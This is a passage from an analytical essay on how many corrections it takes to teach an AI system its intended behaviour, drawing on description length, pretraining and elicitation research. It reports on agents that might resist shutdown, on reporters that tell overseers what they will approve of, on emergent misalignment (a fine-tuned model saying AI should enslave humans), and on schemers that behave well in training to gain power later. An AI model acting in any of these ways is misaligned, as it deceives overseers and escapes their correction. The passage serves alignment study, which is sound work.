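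These objections are mainly about whether a capable, goal-directed agent would remain corrigible and whether anyone can find the right formula. The failure to find one is evidence against a formula of a few lines, but much weaker evidence against a rule of 100,000 bits. A learner might reach such a rule through corrections, although no person could write it. Yudkowsky's argument does bear on L, because if the simplest capable agents resist being switched off, corrigibility takes extra bits to describe and the learner starts out favouring rules without it.

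Later work has tried to remove the conflict between goals. Max Harms's *Corrigibility as Singular Target* (2024) proposes making corrigibility the AI's only goal, so that nothing competes with it. Nayebi's follow-up paper, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), instead ranks five objectives in strict order: deference to humans, keeping the off switch available, truthfulness, low impact and finally the task. He proves that an agent with these priorities is corrigible in a formal model of a human with an off switch. Even with only five objectives, someone still has to specify what counts as a truthful statement or a low-impact action in every situation, and that could take most of the bits.

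Corrigibility is only part of the intended behaviour, whatever its description length. A system that accepts every correction and does nothing else is useless, so developers still have to teach it the rest, and the upper bound on the number of corrections includes the description lengths of both parts. If the system learns corrigibility early, developers can keep correcting it while it learns the rest.

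### What the ceilings cost

The table converts these lengths into human labour, assuming perfect feedback, the weighted vote, and a reviewer who makes one correction a minute for 2,000 hours a year.

| What the description contains | Bits, and so the most mistakes | Person-years of corrections | Fast enough to use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 100-state machine that re-runs evolution | 1,700 | 0.014 | No |
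| Yudkowsky's 1,000-byte example | 8,000 | 0.07 | Hypothetical |
| One person's knowledge of English | 12.5 million | 104 | Probably |
| The part of the genome under selection | 500 million | 4,200 | No |
| The whole genome and one adult's memory | 7.2 billion | 60,000 | No |
| The synapses of one adult brain, at 1 bit each | 10^14 | 830 million | Yes, in a brain |

A company could hire 104 reviewers for a year. At $50,000 each, 60,000 person-years would cost about $3 billion, which only the largest companies could afford. No amount of money would buy 830 million person-years. A learner that keeps a single rule could far exceed these upper bounds.

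Seven billion corrections, enough to cover both the genome and a lifetime's memory, is a small number for automated training. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), each of which provides a known answer for checking a prediction. The corrections would amount to about one for every 2,000 tokens.

The comparison holds only where a program can supply the right answer. A program can look up the next word of an existing text, and it can often check computer code by running tests. Deciding whether a reply was considerate, or whether an action respected someone's wishes, requires a grader that already has the relevant judgement. If developers use a second model as the grader, the system learns that model's judgement, including its errors, and people have to correct the grader instead of the system.

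## What pretraining has already paid for

The upper bound of several billion corrections is for a learner that starts with no knowledge of people. A language model starts with much more, because its developers pretrain it to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of text before anyone corrects it. Much of this text is advice, court judgments, complaints, apologies and novels, and a model can hardly predict it well without representing what people want and what they object to. The strongest argument that a model can learn intended behaviour from few corrections is that the corrections only have to select something it already represents. The number needed would then depend on the conditional description length, which is the number of bits it takes to specify the target to someone who already has the pretrained model.

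Suppose the target's description has two parts, a billion-bit account of human norms and a 1,000-bit pointer that specifies how the system should use the account. Without pretraining, the weighted vote could make up to 1,000,001,000 mistakes. Now suppose the pretraining text eliminates every hypothesis whose description doesn't begin with the account. The pointers form a prefix code, so by Kraft's inequality the surviving weight is at most 2^(-1,000,000,000). The target holds at least a 2^(-1,000) share of that weight, so the vote can make at most 1,000 further mistakes. At one correction a minute, a reviewer would need about 17 hours to correct them, compared with more than 8,000 person-years without pretraining.

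The learner still makes mistakes on the account, but it makes them while predicting text, where the next token corrects each one.

Pretraining does not help the learner choose between pointers. Two hypotheses that share the account and differ only in how the system behaves after pretraining predict the text equally well, so the ratio of their weights stays the same. A rival with a 900-bit pointer therefore begins the correction phase with 2^100 times the target's weight, as it would have without any text.

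### A bound on future errors

Real text doesn't divide hypotheses so neatly. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, prove a general version for Solomonoff's mixture q. The learner has already seen a sequence x of ℓ symbols, and y is whatever comes next. For every computable target p,

log2(p(y|x) / q(y|x)) ≤ K(p|x) + K(ℓ) + c.

K(p|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces p from input x, and K(ℓ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ℓ. The constant c depends on the reference machine but not on the target or the data. The left side is how many more bits of log loss the mixture has on y than the target does. If the target is deterministic, each wrong guess adds at least one bit, so the mixture makes at most K(p|x) + K(ℓ) + c future mistakes, however long y is. If the target is random, the mixture's expected total squared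 error on future predictions, summed over all possible symbols at each step, is at most (K(p|x) + K(ℓ) + c) ln 2.

One example is a sequence that repeats a single picture forever. A random picture of 512 × 512 pixels with 24 bits per pixel takes about 6.3 million bits to describe, so Solomonoff's original bound allows millions of errors. Any sensible predictor would expect the same picture again after seeing it a few times. Once the mixture has seen the picture, the new bound allows only a constant number of further errors, because the picture is all the information needed to describe the target.

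Chernov and colleagues also consider a learner that never sees the picture and is told only whether each guess is right. It may have to try every possible picture, about 2^(6.3 million) guesses. A reviewer who marks a reply as bad without writing a better one gives this kind of feedback, and if there are very many possible replies, the marks alone may be far too slow to teach anything complicated. A learner that has already seen the content needs only enough feedback to select it.

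### Why the bound needs a correction term

Chernov and colleagues show that the bound needs K(ℓ) as well as K(p|x), using a target that produces ℓ zeros and then ones forever. Once the learner has seen the ℓ zeros, a very short program with those zeros as input describes the target ("as many zeros as the input has, then ones"), so K(p|x) is a small constant regardless of ℓ. If the bound held without K(ℓ), the mixture would have to give a 1 at least some fixed probability, perhaps one in a thousand, after every possible number of zeros.

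The naive bound cannot hold. All-zeros has a short program, so the mixture gives a run of zeros of any length at least some fixed probability. The naive bound would also give a 1 at least a fixed probability after any such run. Together these would put the same positive minimum probability on "exactly five zeros, then a 1", on "exactly six zeros, then a 1", and so on. That is impossible, because these infinitely many outcomes exclude one another and their probabilities sum to at most 1. The bound fails because a program that takes x as input can use the point where x ends, which has no special status in the mixture.

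K(ℓ) is the number of bits needed to specify when the change happens, and it is small in practice. For most lengths near the 15 trillion tokens of Llama 3's training text, it is between about 44 and 88 bits, up to an additive constant. An AI system faces a similar change when pretraining ends, since the text it has learned to predict includes fraud and cruelty, and the intended behaviour does not. A target that fits both phases has to imitate everything people write up to a certain point and then behave well, and the theorem adds fewer than about a hundred bits to specify that point.

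The theorem also has difficulty with pasts that are unusual for the target. If a fair coin has come up 0 on all ℓ tosses so far, the mixture becomes nearly certain of another 0, and its expected excess loss on the next toss alone is roughly K(ℓ)/2 bits. Solomonoff's total bound still holds because it averages over sequences and a fair coin almost never produces such a run, but a bound that starts from a particular past can't rely on that average.

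Chernov and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, in which the correction depends on how untypical x is rather than on its length. They measure this by log2(q(x)/p(x)), which is how many bits better the mixture predicted the past than the target did. They round this number up, and the correction is the Kolmogorov complexity of the result. The second theorem also needs a stricter version of K(p|x), in which the program reads x from the beginning without an end marker and must produce the same target however x continues. This version never rises as the learner sees more data, whereas the ordinary K(p|x) can.

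Both theorems concern an uncomputable mixture. For any other Bayes mixture, the future excess loss is at most ln(1/w), where w is the target's weight after the learner has seen x. The example of the billion-bit account used this bound. But the bound only helps if someone can calculate w. Even for Solomonoff's mixture, w is not 2^(-K(p|x)), and Chernov and colleagues leave a conditional bound for general mixtures as an open problem. Nobody can calculate the weight that a pretrained network gives to the intended behaviour, so the practical question is whether anyone can measure something close to it.

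### Excess description length

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure for fine-tuning, which is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller set of examples. Like the regret that Yang and colleagues measured, it starts from the prequential code length, but it subtracts what the same number of new labels would cost the finished model:

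EDL = (ℓ_1 + ℓ_2 + ... + ℓ_n) - n × L_test.

Here ℓ_i is the loss on the i-th label before the model trains on it, and L_test is the final model's average loss on new cases from the same source. The excess description length (EDL) estimates how many bits of the training labels went into improving the model's predictions on new cases.

In the following invented example, three models each train on eight yes-or-no labels. All start with a loss of one bit per label, which is no better than guessing.

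| Model | Loss on each label in turn | Total | Final test loss | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already has the skill | 1.0, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Has to learn the skill | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 5.9 | 0.1 | 5.1 |
| Trains on random labels | 1.0 every time | 8.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The first two models begin and end training with identical performance, so testing them only at those points would not distinguish them. The first makes at most one mistake during training and the second at most five, because each wrong guess uses up at least one bit of the target's description length. The third model's labels contain eight bits, but none of them help with new cases.

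Donoway and colleagues call the first case elicitation, where fine-tuning brings out a capability the model already has from pretraining, and the second teaching, where fine-tuning has to build the capability. As the training set grows, they expect EDL per example to fall steadily in elicitation, because the first few examples bring out most of the capability. In teaching, they expect that it can rise at first. They illustrate this with a task made up of many separate concepts, each of which the model has to see at least once. With 100 equally common concepts, that takes about 519 examples on average. Until the model has seen most of the concepts, its loss on new cases stays high and EDL stays low.

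EDL is zero or more on average if no training step raises the expected loss on new cases. A model that overfits can have a negative EDL. EDL also depends on the training procedure, so changing the learning rate can change it even for the same model and data. EDL is therefore specific to one learner, while K(p|x) is the length of the shortest program of any kind.

A more serious limitation is that EDL weights cases by frequency. A rule that saves one bit on one case in 10,000 lowers the average loss by only 0.0001 bits. Fine-tuning could therefore leave a model's behaviour in rare emergencies completely wrong with almost no effect on its EDL, whereas each such mistake counts toward a mistake bound.

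### How much can one example teach?

As Donoway and colleagues argue, one yes-or-no label can provide many bits about the underlying rule, since it may eliminate all but one of a large set of hypotheses. On average, though, such a label provides at most one bit, the maximum entropy of a yes-or-no answer. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, and only one of them answers yes to some question. A yes gives the learner 10 bits but has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of occurring, and a no gives it almost nothing. Donoway and colleagues are mistaken when they write that the average information a label carries about the rule, its mutual information, can be as large as the logarithm of the number of hypotheses even when the label has little entropy. Mutual information never exceeds the label's entropy. Their own formal result limits what an example adds to EDL in the same way.

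A longer label can carry more information. A paragraph showing how to answer a difficult letter may contain hundreds of bits, so developers who write out good replies can supply a pointer with far fewer corrections than developers who only approve or reject.

### How many bits elicitation takes

*Excess Description Length* previews experiments on Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and a one-billion-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. The tasks included arithmetic and reasoning. When the experimenters shuffled the labels at random, EDL fell to nearly zero, as expected. They also taught some models a related skill, such as multiplication in a different notation, before measuring EDL on the main task. Training on the main task then mostly had to elicit the skill rather than teach it, and the information needed fell by a factor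 of about 10 to 100. This result is the best evidence that EDL detects what a model already knows, because the experimenters had put the knowledge there themselves.

*Bits That Count* (2026) applies the same measure to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. In many cases, a few bits from a single example brought out a large fraction of the model's best performance on a task. Eliciting this performance took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to reach a comparable level.

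Another experiment gives a direct upper limit on the length of the pointer. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) trained only a small random selection of a model's parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands. Anyone who has the pretrained model can reconstruct the modified one from the new values and a short seed for the random selection. At 16 bits per value, the values take 1,600 bits for 100 parameters and 160,000 bits for 10,000. Adding the seed gives upper limits on the conditional description length of the improved behaviour, and the first is well below the optimistic estimate of 10,000 bits for all of the intended behaviour.

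The pointer can be short only if pretraining has already given the model the ability it points to. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length. This brought out substantial reasoning ability in the 32-billion-parameter model. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models improved slightly or got worse, even though their held-out loss fell. A loss-based measure such as EDL can therefore show progress when the ability developers care about has not improved.

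These experiments mostly concern skills whose answers a program can check. Instruction following comes closest to the intended behaviour of an assistant, but it leaves out most of the behaviour people would object to. The results make a short pointer to human norms more plausible, since pretraining covers norms as well as arithmetic, but they do not measure one. Donoway and colleagues also analyse only supervised fine-tuning, where the training data contains the right answers. They leave reinforcement learning, where the model learns from scores for its own outputs, to later work.

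### Does the pointer only move the cost?

Nayebi's lower bounds on the communication needed for agreement suggest an objection. A pointer is a compressed index into a large set of possible values, short only because pretraining has already narrowed the set. The narrowing takes bits too, so pretraining has moved some of the required bits to an earlier stage without reducing the total.

This is correct about the total, as the example with the billion-bit account shows, but some bits take far more tokens to obtain than others. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that a token of pretraining text contains at most about 16 bits of information, so 30 trillion tokens could supply up to 4.8 × 10^14 bits. It also estimates that reinforcement learning on tasks a computer can check takes thousands or even millions of tokens to reveal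 a single bit.

That is far more text than a network can store. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that models in the GPT family can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter, based on training hundreds of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. If the figure holds for larger models, one with a trillion parameters could store 3.6 × 10^12 bits, less than a hundredth of the text's upper limit. A model with 7 billion parameters could store about 25 billion bits, more than three times the 7.2 billion that cover a whole genome and one adult's memory. Lack of storage probably doesn't stop a model from representing human values, though the model also has to store everything else it has learned. Morris and colleagues also found that models memorise until they reach this capacity and then begin to generalise, which suggests that having more text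 than a model can store is useful in itself.

By a rough calculation, pretraining text could be a much cheaper source of information than human corrections. Suppose a pretraining run costs $100 million and each of its 30 trillion tokens carries one useful bit, so that a dollar buys 300,000 bits. A reviewer who earns $50,000 for 2,000 hours of work and makes one yes-or-no correction a minute provides at most 2.4 bits per dollar. Even if only one in a thousand of the bits from text concerned human values, text would still be more than 100 times cheaper per bit.

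So the objection only slightly weakens the optimist's case, which is about how many corrections people must make. It is stronger for information that no text contains, such as the preferences of a customer who has never written them down, or the answers to questions on which people have not yet made up their minds. Pretraining cannot supply those bits, so developers have to get them from people.

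### Representing values and acting on them

In his 2023 essay *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that part of the alignment problem had turned out easier than expected. He said people at MIRI had thought it would be hard to obtain a function that judges outcomes roughly as a person would. He argued that GPT-4 came close to being such a function because it could give sensible moral judgements about situations people described to it. He did not claim that MIRI had expected advanced AI to misunderstand human values, or that GPT-4 was motivated by its judgements.

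Yudkowsky and others associated with MIRI replied that they had always expected a capable AI to understand what people want. They thought the difficulty was making that understanding determine what the AI tries to do. Rob Bensinger had made the same point in a 2013 essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. On this view, good answers to moral questions show that a system learned about human norms in pretraining, but not whether that knowledge determines its choices.

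In terms of description length, the two sides can agree that the account is present and that some pointer to it is short. If a network had a million separate concepts, any of which could serve as its goal, an index that picked out one of them would take only 20 bits, though it is uncertain whether networks store concepts so neatly. A system with a good model of people also has a model of what reviewers will accept, and MIRI's worry, in these terms, is that the instruction to aim at that may be just as short. Developers can use conditional description length to estimate roughly how many corrections the vote would need to find the right pointer, but real training is not a weighted vote, and it may not find the right pointer even if that pointer is short.

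Barnett's argument also supports the optimist more directly. If a model can judge replies about as well as a person, developers can use it as the grader and get corrections using computation instead of human labor. A system that trains against the grader for long enough may find replies that the grader approves of and people would not. People would therefore still have to correct the grader, but this might take far fewer corrections than supervising every answer.

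### How easily later training comes undone

If a few bits can select good behaviour, a few bits may also be enough to select other behaviour. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats training as compression to study what happens when a model is trained further after alignment. A model of limited size has to divide its capacity among its datasets, and the pretraining text is far larger than the alignment data. Under the paper's assumptions, further training worsens the compression of each dataset roughly in inverse proportion to its size. If the pretraining data is a million times larger, the compression of the alignment data worsens about a million times as fast.

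Their first experiment compared how easily a model moves forward through fine-tuning and how easily it moves back. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on helpful, harmless or honest answers, and saved versions at successive stages. They then trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones, and later versions on the answers of earlier ones. The training loss was lower when a model was moving back, so returning was easier than going forward.

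The second experiment measured how fast good behaviour disappeared. Models were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of the wanted behaviour (writing positive film reviews or giving safe answers), then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models with more of the wanted training deteriorated faster at first, and the decline slowed as they approached their behaviour before alignment. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those pretrained on more text.

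This is a problem for mistake bounds, which assume that a hypothesis stays eliminated after a correction rules it out. If later training can restore corrected behaviour, developers may have to make the same corrections again, and the description length no longer limits the total number of corrections. The experiments do not establish that this happens in ordinary patching, because they used training examples that contradicted the earlier ones. Developers whose corrections all agree with one target would not deliberately train on contradictory examples. But customers can fine-tune a model for their own tasks, and some will try to remove its restrictions.

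Donoway and colleagues raise a similar concern about dangerous capabilities. If pretraining has already given a model a harmful skill, people with little data and computing power may be able to bring it out, because the skill would have a short conditional description. Short conditional descriptions also make it easier for developers to train good behaviour.

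## Which rule the feedback singles out

A short description of the intended behaviour limits the number of corrections needed to learn it, but unintended rules can have short descriptions too. After some feedback, if the rival rules that still fit the feedback together weigh R times as much as the target, the weighted vote makes at most log2(1 + R) further mistakes, by the same proof as before. The target's absolute length no longer matters, as in the example of the billion-bit account.

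### A proxy that is 50 bits shorter

Suppose the intended rule takes 200 bits to describe, and the proxy "agree with whatever the user says" takes 150. The proxy has 2^50 times the intended rule's weight, so the vote follows the proxy wherever the two differ. If the proxy is the only surviving rival, a reviewer can still eliminate it with one correction, by supplying the right answer on a case where the two rules give different answers.

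Langosco and colleagues report a proxy of this kind in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They trained a system on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right end of the level, and the system learned to run right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin to random places in a couple of per cent of the training levels was enough to fix this.

The proxy's extra weight may instead be spread over many variants. Each variant could begin with the same 150 bits and use another 50 to state an exception, as in "agree with the user unless the question is about tax". Those 50 bits allow 2^50 variants of 200 bits each. Their combined weight is still 2^(-150), but one correction may leave most of them consistent with the feedback.

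| Rivals that fit the feedback so far | Most further mistakes, weighted vote | Most further mistakes, single-hypothesis learner |
|---|---|---|
| One proxy of 150 bits | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 proxies of 150 bits each | 9 | 1,000 |
| 2^50 variants of 200 bits each | 50 | about 1.1 × 10^15 |

At one correction per second, 1.1 × 10^15 corrections would take about 36 million years. A learner that keeps one hypothesis needs this exponential number of corrections only if each correction refutes just one variant. Comparing the first and last rows shows that the proxy's 50-bit advantage leads to many corrections only when many separate rules share it.

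Noisy feedback makes the advantage harder to overcome even for a single proxy, because the learner can no longer delete a rule after one contradiction. Suppose reviewers are right 90% of the time and the Bayes mixture allows for this. Each labelled disagreement then changes the odds between the two rules by a factor of 9, usually in the target's favour, for an average gain of about 2.5 bits. Overcoming a 50-bit advantage takes about 20 labelled disagreements, or more than 400 if reviewers are right 60% of the time.

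Cases on which the two rules agree do not change the odds, however many there are. Suppose a system gives a million responses a day, the proxy goes wrong on one in a million, and reviewers check one response in a thousand at random. On average, a reviewer first catches a failure after about 1,000 days, by which time there have been about 1,000 failures. Only one of them counts toward the mistake bound. If reviewers never check the kind of case on which the rules differ, the learner makes no counted mistakes and follows the proxy forever.

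### Learning what reviewers approve

Reviewers can also make systematic errors. If they endorse the proxy's answer in 60% of labelled disagreements, each further label on average moves weight from the target to the proxy, so collecting more feedback makes the system worse.

The rule "give the answer the reviewer will approve of" is even harder to eliminate, because when the label is the reviewer's approval, no label can contradict it. The mistake bound limits only disagreements with the labels, so a learner can satisfy it while learning to please reviewers.

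Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examine this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions and picks a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so the video looks good even though the diamond is gone. The AI's predictor must represent the tampering somewhere, or it couldn't predict the video.

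The developers therefore train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal state. They can label only cases that people understand. Two reporters give the same answers on all of those:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's own picture of the situation into human terms and answers from that.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from seeing the video and the actions, and gives that answer.

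When the tampering is too clever for people to notice, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

With perfect labels, both reporters have the same training loss. If a person mislabels one case, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and the direct translator doesn't, so training favours the simulator. A learner that deletes every contradicted hypothesis would then delete the direct translator, which is the target. In the earlier example, labelled disagreements removed the proxy instead.

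A penalty on description length could favour either reporter. Both lengths are measured given the predictor, which already exists. The direct translator needs a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones. The dictionary is short if the predictor has something close to the concept "diamond", but it could be very long if the predictor works with concepts that nobody has words for. The human simulator needs a model of how people reach conclusions, and the length of that model does not grow as the predictor's concepts become stranger. So for an advanced enough predictor, the simulator may be shorter, especially if pretraining on human writing has already supplied the model of human judgement.

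Christiano and colleagues also consider penalising computation. This seems to help the direct translator, which can reuse the predictor's inferences about what is happening, while the human simulator has to do a person's reasoning from scratch. They conclude that the penalty does not solve the problem by itself. Another proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since the simulator ignores most of that state. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample, a reporter that uses the internal state only as a source of random numbers for choosing among the situations a person would consider possible. Where the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator, this reporter is too.

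The evidence from real models is a little more encouraging. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Probes on the middle layers could usually recover the correct answer even when the model's output was wrong, so the models still represented the truth in a form that a simple function could find. But the experimenters knew the correct answers, and the hard cases for the reporter are those where nobody knows them.

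### Separating values from errors

An AI could try to avoid labels by inferring what people want from what they do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) proves that this fails in a similar way, even if the AI knows exactly what a person would do in every situation.

A person can be modelled as a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. An AI has to infer both from the person's behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour, so behaviour alone does not rule out any reward function.

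The standard remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation, here the pair with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity. Mindermann and Armstrong list several pairs that fit the behaviour perfectly:

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the person's actual behaviour, whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Never makes a mistake |
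| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | -1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Always does the worst thing possible |
| The true planner, applied to the reward with its sign reversed | The true reward with its sign reversed | Wants the opposite of what they really want |

The pairs in the first three rows are called degenerate. The proof that they are about as short as any that fit starts with any pair that reproduces the behaviour. A short program can run that pair's planner on its reward function to get the behaviour, and another short program can turn the behaviour into any of the degenerate pairs. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most c bits longer than the shortest pair that fits, where c is the length of these conversion programs. The pair in the last row is within c bits of the true one, because a program only has to reverse two signs. If a man on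 a diet eats a cake, the AI cannot tell from simplicity whether he wanted the cake, slipped, or hates cake and always does what he hates.

Like every statement about Kolmogorov complexity, the theorem depends on the programming language. Mindermann and Armstrong assume a reasonable language, meaning one in which the conversions are short.

They also conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is longer than the degenerate ones. A reasonable pair has to record the size of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, so choosing one explanation requires information that the behaviour does not contain.

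Daniel Kokotajlo challenged the conjecture, the more vulnerable part of the argument, in a 2019 reply titled *Occam's Razor May Be Sufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. If something like desires and planning does produce people's behaviour, the shortest program for that behaviour may compute it from desires and planning, and the true pair would then be about as short as the degenerate ones. This reply does not help with the reversed pair, which stays within c bits of the true one however long the true one is.

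The problem does not show up in a mistake bound. All these pairs predict the same behaviour, so watching people can never provide a labelled example on which the pairs disagree, and an AI could predict a person perfectly while pursuing the opposite of what the person wants. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that the AI needs normative assumptions about what people value or how rational they are, which no observation can supply. They point out that people must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about each other's wishes and mistakes.

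Correction is one way to supply such an assumption. A reviewer who marks a reply as bad gives evidence about what is wanted, if the AI assumes that reviewers are right more often than not. A single reliable verdict is enough to tell the true reward from its reverse. The assumption about reviewers is also normative, but it is short, and developers make it whenever they train on feedback.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

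Experiments on language models give some evidence about which rule training selects when several fit. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. An earlier paper by the group, *Emergent Misalignment*, describes a fine-tuned GPT-4o that said AI should enslave humans. It gave misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance.

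At least two rules fit the training data: write insecure code and otherwise behave as before, or be harmful in general. For a model that already has a concept of a malicious character, the general rule may be shorter, because a description of the narrow one has to include where the harm stops. When Betley and colleagues added a benign purpose to the same data, such as teaching computer security, the broad misalignment did not appear. A helpful assistant would then also write the insecure code, so the data no longer favours a harmful character.

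Soligo and colleagues (2026) tested the preference for the general rule directly in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. Their models learned the narrow rule only when training added a penalty for changing their answers on other subjects. The general solution reached a lower training loss and held up better when perturbed. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and report a consistent one. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules, looking for a run that fitted the advice equally well but stayed better behaved elsewhere, and did not find a clear case.

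A lower loss for a change of a given size is not the same as a shorter description, although the two may well be related. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) offers evidence that the general rule is a pointer to something the model already contains. Before any harmful training, Nadaf identified a small set of directions in the activations of a 14-billion-parameter model by comparing its activations when its instructions described the speaker as reckless and when they described the speaker as cautious. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. The evidence comes from one model, and removing the directions also stopped it from learning the narrow behaviour,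 so the intervention doesn't isolate the general rule. Nadaf also didn't reproduce the effect of a benign purpose, as models trained on code with an educational framing gave misaligned answers at least as often as those trained on the plain insecure code.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that the models learn a general rule. They took 822 test prompts and measured how far each one lay from the training data in the original model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, the nearer prompts drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of -0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They calculated the correlation from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer where it was strongest, so distance predicts the answer to any single prompt less well than this suggests. Presenting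 the same content as code instead of advice also reduced the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average.

On this account, the models learn something between the two rules, roughly "be harmful on prompts like these", where the model's own representations determine which prompts are alike. This makes the outcome hard to predict from an English description, because a rule that looks narrow to the developers may be long in the model's code, and prompts that the model represents similarly may not look similar to the developers.

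The same tendency could let developers correct a model with less feedback. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on small amounts of harmless data, even if unrelated to alignment, can reverse the misalignment. If one correction changes behaviour on many subjects, developers don't have to remove errors one at a time, as they would in the million-rival example. But a single bad batch of feedback can affect just as many subjects.

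### Whether training prefers the truth

If models preferred rules with short descriptions, they might filter out false rules that are longer than the true one. Krestnikov (2026) tried to test this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* but eventually withdrew the claim. He trained models from scratch on mathematical problems. In the main experiments, each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. The errors were random in some training sets and followed one consistent false rule in others.

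He measured how the model divided its probability between the correct solution and all the incorrect ones that the error generator could have produced. A model that merely reproduces the frequencies in its training data gives the correct solution 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59.0%, while smaller models trained on the same data showed no preference for it. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the correct solution got between 43.5% and 48.8% at the four model sizes he tested, mostly falling short of 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter.

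The theory of the Bayes mixture gives no reason to expect a preference here. The process that produced the training data gives each answer half the time, so a converged learner should do the same, whichever rule is shorter. Description length affects how quickly the learner converges. The 59% result is therefore unexpected, though modest.

Krestnikov's most direct test of description length used a series of increasingly long false rules. Each rule multiplied two numbers correctly, then added an offset that the first number selected from a fixed table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries. A larger table takes more bits to describe, so if models filter out long rules, the correct answer's share should rise with table size.

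| Entries in the false rule's table | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer's share against the one false answer in the data | 55.6% | 60.7% | 67.2% | 71.8% |
| Correct answer's share against every false answer the table allows | 55.6% | 51.9% | 52.6% | 51.3% |

The share seems to rise in the first row because the models did not fully learn the larger tables. A model that has learned that the answer is wrong by some offset, but not which one, spreads its probability over many false answers. Suppose it gives 50% to the correct answer and 5% to each of ten false ones. The correct answer is ten times as likely as any single false one, even though the false answers together also get 50%. Adding up the probabilities of all the false answers removes this effect, and the share no longer rises with the length of the rule. A similar experiment with several competing false rules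 failed for the same reason.

The models' ability to predict the error mattered more. In a further experiment, Krestnikov scored every model against the same kind of family of false answers and varied only how the training data chose among them. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer's share was 54.9% when the choice was random and 43.4% when it depended on one visible digit, a rule the model could learn. Even then, the correct answer was more likely than the false answer the digit selected. Krestnikov cannot tell whether the lower share reflects a move towards the false system or less confidence in the correct answer. His general result also has one exception, the one-entry rule in the ladder, which is perfectly consistent but still left the correct answer with a share of more than half.

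These results come from small models learning arithmetic, and pretraining on contradictory text is different from correction by reviewers. If the pattern still carries over, reviewers' unrelated mistakes do limited damage, but a misconception they share is as learnable as the truth, and which one a model learns depends on how often each appears. When 60% of solutions followed the false rule, models preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons.

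### Counting the goals that fit

Some rivals would fit all feedback by design. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) defines a schemer as a model that behaves well in training as a way of gaining power later. Almost any long-term goal could motivate such behaviour, while well-behaved models need fairly specific goals, so Carlsmith argues that there are "more" schemers than well-behaved models among those that do well in training. He also discusses a version of the argument based on simplicity, in which training can produce a schemer with a very simple goal because almost any goal will do, while the intended goal may be complicated.

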